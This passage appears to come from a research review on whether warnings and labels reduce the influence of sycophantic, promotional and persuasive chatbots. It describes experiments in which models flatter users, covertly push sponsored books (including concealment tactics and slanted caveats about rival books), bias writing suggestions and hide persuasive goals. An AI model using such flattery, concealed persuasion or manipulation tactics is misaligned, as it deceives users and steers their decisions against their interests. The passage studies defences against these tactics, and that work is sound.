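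The inconclusive results aren't evidence that the banners work either. With groups of this size, even a banner with no effect would fail to meet the rule almost one time in four. But if the sycophancy banner really lowered self-perceived rightness by 0.08, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about 30 percent of the time.

Rightness was slightly lower with all three banners, but that may be only because each was compared with the same group of people who saw no banner. If that group happened to feel unusually sure of themselves, all three banners would seem to have helped. The basic banner gives some reason to suspect this, since its result was within 0.03 of the sycophancy banner's even though it didn't mention sycophancy.

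Combining the two groups that read about sycophancy gives a more precise estimate, although this was not one of the preregistered comparisons. Rightness falls by about 0.09 (interval roughly −0.18 to 0.01), which is still inconclusive. Repair intent rises by about 0.03 (interval roughly −0.07 to 0.12), which would meet the rule. This is fairly good evidence that such warnings don't make people much more willing to repair a relationship, but it remains unclear whether they make people slightly less sure that they were right.

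The gap between perception and influence is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The sycophancy banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and self-perceived rightness by 0.08. Only one of these results is significant, but the effects are almost the same size. The researchers compared each banner with no banner on each measure but don't report testing whether a banner changed trust more than rightness. The gap is clearest for the impact banner, which lowered moral trust by 0.16 but barely changed repair intent.

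### How much of the influence could a banner have removed?

Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot. The experiment had no group with a neutral chatbot, or with none, so it can't show how much the chatbot influenced people or what share of that influence a banner removed. It also can't show how far the warnings offset the extra trust that sycophancy creates, although Ibrahim and colleagues write that the warnings do offset it.

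The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues used a similar chatbot, eight rounds of chat and the same influence measures, so it can be used to make a rough guess at how much of the chatbot's influence the sycophancy banner would remove. In that experiment, the difference between a chatbot that endorsed people and one that disapproved was about 0.6 standard deviations for rightness and 0.25 for repair intent. By comparison, the banner would have removed about 13 percent of the influence on rightness and about a quarter of the influence on repair intent. The confidence intervals range from a slight increase in influence to a reduction of about a third for rightness and two thirds for repair intent.

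These percentages are only illustrative because they compare two separate experiments, and the earlier one had no neutral chatbot. The influence of flattery alone could be smaller, in which case the same banner would have removed a larger share of it.

The study's threshold of 0.15 has a problem. If sycophancy lowers repair intent by 0.25, a banner that halved that effect would raise repair intent by about 0.13. The study's rule treats that as too small to matter, but most people would probably welcome a free banner that halved the harm.

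The chatbot's instructions also made it harder for the banner to work than it would be in everyday use. A user who becomes suspicious of an ordinary chatbot can ask it to argue the sister's side, or to put accuracy first, as in the *FIGS* tests. The chatbot in this experiment was instructed not to let users change its behaviour, so suspicious participants had to correct for the flattery or think of the other person's side without its help. Ibrahim and colleagues report only the survey answers, so we can't tell whether people who saw a warning asked more sceptical questions.

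### Did any of the warnings backfire?

The banners in this experiment did not backfire on either influence measure, and the intervals suggest that any harm was probably small. The sycophancy banner could have raised self-perceived rightness by at most 0.03 standard deviations and lowered repair intent by at most 0.05. The limits for the impact banner are 0.02 and 0.12.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may give users "a false sense of protection". Their experiment didn't measure whether people felt protected, but people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again both fell when they saw the banner. If the banner had reassured them, we might expect one or the other to rise.

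The experiment could have missed another kind of harm because it counts any fall in self-perceived rightness as an improvement, even though some participants were presumably in the right. If a warning persuaded one of them to apologise for something that wasn't their fault, that would count as a success. Detecting this harm would require an independent judgement of each conflict, such as the Reddit community verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used to test models.

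Two other studies from 2026 have similar findings. Ye, Kraut and Rathje state their conclusion in their title, *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness*. Such interventions target users and leave the model unchanged. "Appeal" corresponds to a perception measure and "persuasiveness" to an influence measure, so this is the same gap that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

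The other study is Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. In research on persuasion, inoculation means preparing people for a manipulative message so that they can resist it. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. Overconfidence, or being surer of a view than the evidence justifies, is a natural outcome to study because a chatbot that agrees with users on politics may make them more certain of their views without changing them.

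Both conclusions describe a lack of effect, not a backfire. As with the banners, how much weight they deserve depends on how large an improvement the confidence intervals rule out.

In other circumstances, warnings about AI can reduce its influence on political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of chatbots that mostly argued against what participants already believed.

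### Why users miss sycophancy in their own chats

The sycophancy banner leaves users to work out when the chatbot is agreeing with them too readily. This is difficult because of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. A user who thinks the sister was rude will probably accept "anyone would have felt hurt" as fair. Only users who already doubt that they were right will see the reply as flattery, and they need the warning less.

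PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In conversations about politics, participants regarded chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased, a problem the researchers call "blindness to sycophantic AI". People therefore seem to judge a chatbot's bias partly by how much it disagrees with them, and by that standard a chatbot that always agreed would look unbiased.

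Users may also fail to notice flattery because they are used to it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants talked to a model in its default form, to mildly and strongly sycophantic versions, and to an objective one. They rated the objective version as less respectful than the other three, but their ratings of the default model didn't differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the default model was already quite sycophantic, which would make the similar ratings reasonable.

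People can miss sycophancy even when it leads them into mistakes they could in principle discover. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied novices working on problem-solving tasks with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic one misled them, and most did not realise that it was excessively agreeable. Their tasks had right and wrong answers, whereas someone discussing a family quarrel may never get such clear feedback.

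Some of the bias lies in what a chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues compared their two chatbots' replies and found that the sycophantic one was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it can only suggest why sycophancy made people less willing to repair the relationship. But a user would find such an omission hard to spot, because each sentence about their hurt feelings may be reasonable even when the reply leaves out how the other person felt. A banner about agreement and validation doesn't direct the user's attention to what is missing.

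Still, many users notice some forms of sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected ChatGPT users' accounts of it. Many found it irritating rather than harmful, and complained especially about flattery in the opening lines of replies, which they said made the chatbot less efficient and less credible. Some described more serious effects, such as ChatGPT praising trivial ideas as groundbreaking, or a need for its approval that they compared to an addiction. But only about 0.26 percent of users raised concerns about an inflated or distorted self-image.

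These accounts can't show how often sycophancy goes unnoticed, because people who missed it had nothing to report. But they suggest that exaggerated praise is easier to recognise than quiet agreement. The chatbot in the banner experiment had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and to treat the user's choices as sensible in context. Such replies sound more like ordinary kindness than like the gushing openings ChatGPT users complained about.

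Users may also notice that a chatbot is supportive without noticing that its support is unjustified. When Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, they used participants' impressions to help confirm that each behaved as intended. So people can recognise that a chatbot is supportive, but to correct for its influence, they also have to consider that it would have supported them even if they had been wrong.

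## "Sponsored" labels in a shopping chatbot, and warnings about a slanted writing assistant

A sycophantic chatbot can be too agreeable in any reply, so a banner can only describe the bias in general terms. Paid promotion is easier to mark because a label can appear beside the specific products that a company has paid to have recommended, and the user learns which products the advice favors.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a "Sponsored" label in an online bookshop's chatbot. It is probably the closest AI counterpart to the experiments on human advisors with a financial conflict of interest. More than half of the people who saw the label still chose a book the chatbot was promoting.

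### Five ways to sell an e-book

The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each chose one title from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it. The researchers chose a random fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would have picked one about 20 percent of the time.

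Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search.** An ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- **Chat.** A chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to "strongly nudge" the user toward sponsored books and never mention the sponsorship.
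- **Persuasion with a label.** The chatbot had similar sales instructions. But the researchers told participants at the start that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of them.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot also had to avoid raising suspicion, for example by keeping all its descriptions about the same length.

The four chat conditions used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

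| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

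Putting sponsored books first made little difference, whether on a search page or in a chat. The sales talk had a far larger effect.

### How much did the label help?

Without a label, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to 41.2 percentage points above the 20 percent expected by chance. With the label and the briefing, the share was still 35.5 points above chance, so the disclosure reduced the excess by 5.7 points, or about a seventh.

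That estimate is imprecise. The two shares have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from an increase of roughly 1 point to a decrease of 12.6. The label may have done nothing or may have removed almost a third of the excess, but it is very unlikely to have removed most of it.

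Salvi and colleagues had predicted a significant reduction but did not find one. However, they planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, and they used a strict significance test because they were making ten comparisons. If the label really lowered the share by 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would detect the reduction under that test only about 14 percent of the time.

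The comparison is also weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned to see the label or not, which the confidence interval doesn't account for. The researchers ran the unlabelled persuasion condition in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, in two separate studies, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The labelled and concealed conditions were run together, so comparing them is more reliable. With labelled persuasion, 55.5 percent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 40.7 percent with concealed persuasion. A shop that wanted to sell sponsored books would have done better with strong, labelled persuasion than with the gentler, concealed kind.

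This makes the label a weak deterrent. Disclosure improved advice in the dot-guessing experiments mainly because many advisors gave up their conflict of interest. A shop has little commercial reason to do the same if labels reduce how often users choose sponsored products by less than a tenth.

### Did the models push harder once the books had labels?

Advisors in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosure. The bookshop models had the information to do the same, because their instructions stated that the shop would mark sponsored books, but they don't seem to have done so. Their descriptions of sponsored books were longer than those of other books by 67 words when the label was absent and 64 words when it was present, and their persuasive tactics were nearly the same in both cases.

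This is only limited evidence that models don't exaggerate strategically. Both sets of instructions required strong persuasion, so the models had little room to be more persuasive. A model with milder instructions might respond differently to the same information.

The models did change one tactic when the label was present. They occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as blog readers seem to have taken a disclosed payment as a sign of expertise.

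### The slant in the other four descriptions

The label marked the sponsored book, but much of the bias was in how the chatbot described the others. Salvi and colleagues had three language models check every description for 11 tactics and counted a tactic only when all three found it. In the unlabelled persuasion condition, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of the other books, and flat, minimal wording was 42 points more common.

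Caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives. Praise for the sponsored book did not predict the choice, but almost every conversation contained it, so the analysis had few conversations without it for comparison. These correlations may not be causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation and some shoppers may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

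If these tactics did influence the choices, the label drew attention to the wrong text. Suppose a shopper asks for a war novel and gets five suggestions, the first labeled "Sponsored". The label is a reason to discount the glowing paragraph about that book, but the remark that the third book is slow in the middle has no label. To correct fully for the bias, the shopper would have to think better of the other four books, even though the chatbot has written almost nothing encouraging about them.

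### What shoppers noticed and what they regretted

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked the books that the chatbot or search page had seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the proportion of these picks that were sponsored. Participants who hadn't noticed bias scored zero. Detection accuracy averaged 17.9 percent with unlabelled persuasion and 35.1 percent with the label.

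Salvi and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that nearly two in three people who saw the label "still failed to correctly identify" the promoted products. Only people who reported bias were asked which books the chatbot had favoured, and in the labelled condition their picks were right 87 percent of the time. The other 60 percent, who didn't report bias, had been briefed on the promotion and had seen the labels. Some of them may not have regarded open advertising as "bias". The researchers suggest another explanation, that shoppers registered the label but didn't use it to judge the chatbot's advice. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

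The debriefing gives some support to the researchers' explanation. Participants first chose whether to keep their book or take $1, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points after unlabelled persuasion and 5.0 after labelled persuasion.

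In the labelled group, 23 of the roughly 155 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar after the debriefing, and three switched the other way. The group had known about the promotion from the start, so the debriefing must have added something. Salvi and colleagues point out that the debriefing, unlike the labels, presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. The estimates of the two falls are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the label, since the fall could plausibly have been up to 4 points smaller among people who had seen it.

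None of this shows the chatbot left shoppers worse off. Sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and people in the persuasion conditions were about as confident as everyone else that their book suited them. Most preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about $7, so they may not have cared much which one they picked. People might take a label more seriously when buying a laptop or an insurance policy, but higher stakes don't guarantee that they will. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a bank's chatbot promoted the worse of two funds, and disclosure didn't protect investors.

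### How ChatGPT labels its ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's policy that ads are clearly labeled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. A trade article from June, *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), reports that the label has since changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the box to the right-hand side.

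If the answers are independent of the ads, these ads resemble the bookshop's search and chat conditions more than its persuasion conditions. The label is also easier to act on, because a user can ignore the box without doubting the answer above it. This protection comes from keeping the ad separate from the answer, and users have to trust that the two are separate.

A newer format, OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, is closer to the chatbot that sold books. OpenAI started testing it in September with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an ad can open a labelled conversation with a business's sponsored agent, separate from the conversation in which the ad appeared (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*).

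Putting a company's agent in a separate chat may help, because users who open that chat have chosen to talk to a seller. In the bookshop experiment, the same chatbot searched the catalogue and promoted the sponsored books, often in a single reply. Users might be more guarded in a separate chat, or they might extend their trust in ChatGPT to any agent they meet inside it. The experiment had no separate sales chat, so it can't show which is more likely.

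OpenAI reported in March that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". That isn't evidence that the labeling works, because trust would also stay the same if users never noticed the labels.

### A writing assistant that takes sides

The shoppers read a chatbot's advice and then made a choice, whereas biased autocomplete suggests text while the user is still writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

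Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the work in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group had no help. A second group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 and could press the tab key to accept them. Each suggestion was about 24 words long and favoured testing. A third group read the AI's arguments in a fixed list, then wrote without the assistant.

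People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The assistant also shifted attitudes more than the list did, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. However, people may have paid less attention to the list than to suggestions that kept appearing as they typed.

About 30 percent of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. The researchers infer that just seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. This evidence is weaker than the main result because these participants chose not to use the suggestions, and some may have ignored them because they already agreed with them and had plenty to write.

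The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some used a GPT-4 writing assistant whose suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's side, and the attitudes of participants without it did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it immediately afterwards.

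Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "We told people before, and after, to be careful, and nothing helped."

The experiment may not have been large enough to show that warnings have no effect. It needed at least four groups: people with no assistant, the assistant alone, the assistant with a warning beforehand, and the assistant with a debriefing afterwards. With four groups, each would average about 275 people, and a comparison of groups this size could easily fail to detect a warning that removed a fifth of the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither intervention "made any dent", and also that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence. The second statement is safer because it allows for a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

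The content of the warning also matters. Dolan describes it as a warning about bias, but Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation. Someone watching for misinformation would check whether each suggestion was true, but a one-sided essay can pass that check because every argument in it may be accurate.

### Why writing the words oneself may defeat a warning

To discount advice, people have to keep it separate from their own opinion. A car buyer can write down the mechanic's valuation and subtract something from it. Someone who has written an essay with a biased assistant has no such figure to adjust. The essay mixes the AI's sentences with their own, and some of their own would have been different without the suggestions. Most participants in these experiments also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments, so they could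 accept that the tool was biased and still see nothing in their own opinion to correct.

Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons why biased writing might change attitudes, none of which the experiments tested:

- **Cognitive dissonance.** People feel uncomfortable when their words and their opinions don't match, so they bring their opinions closer to what they have written.
- **Self-perception.** People work out what they think partly by looking at what they have said or done, including what they have just written.
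- **Biased scanning.** Writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and these are then the easiest to remember when a survey asks for an opinion.

A warning should weaken the first two. Someone who knows that the tool was pushing one side has an excuse for what they wrote and less reason to treat it as a guide to their own beliefs. A warning would do less to counter biased scanning, because knowing that the arguments came from a biased source doesn't bring opposing arguments to mind. Biased scanning therefore explains the failure of both warnings somewhat better. But people who don't believe the tool affected their essay wouldn't use the excuse, so the other two explanations remain possible.

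The same difficulty could arise in the quarrel with the sister. Suppose the user asks the chatbot for help writing to her, and it suggests a paragraph about how hurtful her behaviour was. The user changes a few words and adds an example. The banner gave the user a reason to doubt the chatbot's opinion, but the paragraph now feels like the user's own account of what happened. A sycophantic assistant would also suggest what the user already believes, so it might make the user more certain without changing their mind. These experiments, in which the suggestions always favoured one fixed side, were not designed to measure that effect.

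Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning works only if it appears alongside the biased suggestions. The bookshop's labels appeared beside the recommendations, and their effect was small at best, so better timing alone may not be enough. But those labels only identified a sponsored product, without pointing out which sentences were slanted or supplying what the chatbot had left out.

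## Two warnings that did reduce an AI's influence

Two kinds of warning did reduce an AI's influence. One was a short text that people read before a chatbot tried to change their political views. The other was alerts that appeared during a conversation when a separate program detected manipulation. The banners above a sycophantic chatbot and the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on what people decided.

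### A text to read before the chat

Orchinik and Rand tested the text in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants answered a political question, chatted with a model for at least three exchanges, and answered the question again. The researchers instructed the model to change participants' minds. It argued against anyone whose first answer was below 40 or above 60 on a 100-point scale, and the researchers picked its side at random for people in between.

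Some participants first read a general warning that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may select information that favours one side.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four opinion questions with a choice of whether $100 should go to a charity that works against gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. This experiment added a specific warning, which was the general warning plus a statement of which answer the model would argue for.

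| Warning | Effect on attitude change, in points out of 100 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General (housing) | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| General (15 topics) | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Specific (15 topics) | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

The housing result is the most reliable. The estimated effects in the second experiment were larger but much less precise, and the general warning's effect there fell just short of statistical significance.

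Naming the direction of persuasion had no detectable added effect in the second experiment, where the results for the two warnings differed by only 0.27 points (p = 0.86). But the interval around that difference extends roughly 3 points either way, so the specific warning could have worked almost twice as well as the general one without the experiment detecting it. The extra sentence may also have told participants little, because the model's first reply would have made its position obvious.

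The warning did not detectably lower trust in generative AI as a whole. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. Ibrahim and colleagues seemed to find the reverse, with banners that lowered trust without clearly changing decisions, but they asked about trust in the chatbot people had just used. Someone can distrust one chatbot without thinking less of AI in general.

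### Did the warning halve the model's influence?

Orchinik and Rand's main result is that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1 percent (interval 36.8 to 59.5). But when they combined the same experiments in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved toward the model's side.

The paper's figure shows how the researchers arrived at the larger percentage. It contains 32 estimates: two from the housing experiment, one for factual and one for emotional appeals, and 30 from the other experiment, which had two warnings for each of 15 topics. The researchers divided each reduction by the shift among people who had discussed the same topic, or heard the same kind of appeal, without a warning. They then averaged the 32 percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An average of percentages can be very different from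 one average divided by another.

Part of the gap probably arises because the two averages in points weight the experiments differently. The average reduction of 2.06 points is close to the housing result, which was by far the most precise. The average shift of 8.42 points probably reflects both experiments more evenly, because shifts varied widely (the interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34).

For example, suppose a warning removes 2 points of a 4-point shift in one experiment (50 percent) and 5 points of a 12-point shift in another (42 percent). If the average reduction gives the first experiment nine times the weight of the second, it is 2.3 points. Dividing that by the unweighted average shift of 8 points gives 29 percent, which is lower than the reduction in either experiment. The figure of a quarter may be too low for the same reason.

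But 48 percent may be too high. In the second experiment, each group had only about 27 people per topic, so chance could easily move a group's average by several points. Suppose the warning really cuts the shift from 8 points to 6, a reduction of 25 percent. If the unwarned group shifts by 12 points on one topic and 4 on another, while the warned group shifts by 6 on both, the first topic appears to show a 50 percent reduction and the second a 50 percent increase.

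These errors don't cancel out, because a percentage based on a large shift looks more precise. If all four averages are equally precise in points, the first topic gets about 23 times as much weight as the second, and the combined reduction is 46 percent.

Both percentages may also be too low. People who give an extreme answer often give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. In these experiments, that shift would usually look like movement toward the model's side. A warning can't prevent it, so counting it as persuasion makes the share that the warning removed look smaller. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is a reasonable reading, but the estimates in points are safer.

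### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A simpler comparison gives better evidence that a warning can halve persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that supposedly came from a campaign promoting a policy. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about what they had read beforehand.

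| Disclosure | Shift toward the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to conceal its goal. This disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (interval 4.4 to 9.2). The result doesn't depend on averaging percentages across small groups.

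The label alone, like the basic banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, made no meaningful difference, although almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. At least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but these results suggest that doing so does little to protect users from persuasion.

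The experiment can't show which part of the fuller disclosure reduced the AI's influence. People may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the goal, which is a good reason for suspicion and would not normally appear in a chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose 60 policy issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in an earlier study, so there was more influence to remove than on most topics.

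### Older research on forewarning

Both experiments draw on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people know something about how others try to influence them, and they use that knowledge to resist once they recognise an attempt. A warning can help them recognise one. Consistent with this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had read the chatbot's instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. These people also reported more counterarguing. But the researchers asked about this after measuring attitudes, so they can't establish that counterarguing caused the resistance.

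Psychologists had tested such warnings for decades before chatbots. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people received a message that opposed their views, with or without a warning beforehand. A negative number in the table means that warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people.

| Type of warning or situation | Effect of the warning (d) | Number of studies |
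|---|---|---|
| All warnings | −0.38 | 17 |
| Warning of an intent to persuade | −0.45 | 5 |
| Warning of the topic and position | −0.42 | 7 |
| Warning of all three | −0.39 | 3 |
| Topic that mattered to people | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic that mattered little | −0.01 | 6 |
| Unrelated task after the warning | 0.20 | 3 |

People who knew only that someone would try to persuade them resisted about as much as people who also knew the topic and position. This fits Orchinik and Rand's finding that naming the direction had no detectable additional effect.

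The importance of the topic made a much larger difference. In some of the studies, students heard about a new university policy, such as an additional exam, that would start immediately or years later. Warnings helped when the policy would affect the students soon and did almost nothing when it wouldn't. They also lost their effect when people had to do an unrelated task before the message. Wood and Quinn infer from these results that a warning works by prompting people to think of arguments for their own view.

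In seven studies, people forewarned of a message still ended up closer to its position than people who received neither a warning nor a message (d = 0.21), so forewarning didn't fully protect them.

Researchers could also wrongly conclude that a warning backfired if they measured opinions only after the warning and before the message. In 20 studies that measured opinions at that point, warned people had already moved toward the position they were about to hear (d = 0.37). Wood and Quinn think people did this to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift seems to have been temporary, because it largely disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message.

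All these messages argued against what people believed, so people had to resist the message to defend their own view. But a sycophantic chatbot usually argues for what the user already believes.

### A warning can also weaken good advice

The models in Orchinik and Rand's experiments argued about contested political questions, so it is hard to say whether resisting them left people better off. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot with more useful information to offer. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold.

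One group saw no notice. Another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and one of these also saw information and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI to that party.

The general notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, and the interval rules out a reduction of much more than a sixth. The two partisan warnings reduced persuasion by 23 percent (interval 9 to 35) and 28 percent (16 to 40). So naming the direction of the bias mattered, perhaps because the general notice mentioned only bias, not an intention to persuade. The partisan warnings also named the direction most likely to provoke people. After the stronger one, participants wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT.

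After the stronger partisan warning, 22 percent of participants completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 34 percent of those who saw no notice. If the economists are right, the warning backfired, even though people responded to it as intended. The warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots, but only by 0.10 standard deviations.

Orchinik and Rand point out that their warning might also weaken beneficial persuasion, and they didn't test it on a model giving accurate corrections.

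### Alerts at the moment of manipulation

Warnings can also appear during the chat itself. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a program that points out suspicious replies as they appear. In their preregistered experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research the pros and cons of social media for a presentation at work. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained one of five scripted forms of manipulation:

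- **Sycophancy.** The chatbot complimented the user's judgement and then made a suggestion.
- **Brand bias.** It described one option warmly and gave the other a single plain sentence.
- **Anthropomorphism.** It claimed human memories or sensations, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking.** It introduced a topic that the user hadn't raised as if it followed naturally.
- **Harmful suggestions.** For example, it encouraged the user to include client names in the presentation.

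After each of these replies, participants accepted or declined the suggestion, except in the brand bias case, where they chose between two options. The researchers counted how often participants followed the chatbot.

A second model checked each of the chatbot's replies. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, and a message appeared with the suspected tactic and a prompt to think again. One group could dismiss the message, while another had to write a response before continuing. Two other groups received no alerts but read a briefing about the five tactics before they started. One of these groups also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

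| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot | Manipulative replies flagged by users |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts with a required response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the simple alerts significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. In one choice between two Paris hotels, the chatbot recommended the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who received simple alerts.

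The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. The averages and spreads that Poonsiriwong and colleagues report imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 percentage points for the 18-point reduction. Compliance was also a secondary outcome. The main outcome was how often users flagged manipulative replies themselves, and no intervention significantly improved it.

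The experiment provides weaker evidence that the other approaches fail. Both briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). The gap of about 6 points between briefings and simple alerts could easily be due to chance.

The result for the required response is more puzzling, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that it would protect people most. Three of the studies in Wood and Quinn's review gave some reason to expect this, since people who wrote down their thoughts after a warning resisted strongly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a response may have used up the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's reply. They didn't test this, and the two alert groups didn't differ significantly, so there may be no real difference to explain.

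### How far would alerts work outside the experiment?

The tasks made resistance to the chatbot unusually easy to measure, but they were also unusually artificial, since nobody had to pay for the hotel or give the presentation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think people might examine advice more carefully when a decision has real consequences, in which case alerts would add less. But users might also find it harder to reject advice they want to follow.

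The scripts also made manipulation easier to detect than usual, because the chatbot's instructions for each tactic closely matched the definitions the second model used to look for it. Even so, a typical participant in the simple-alert group received nearly nine correct alerts and about four for replies without scripted manipulation, so about a third of the alerts were probably false alarms.

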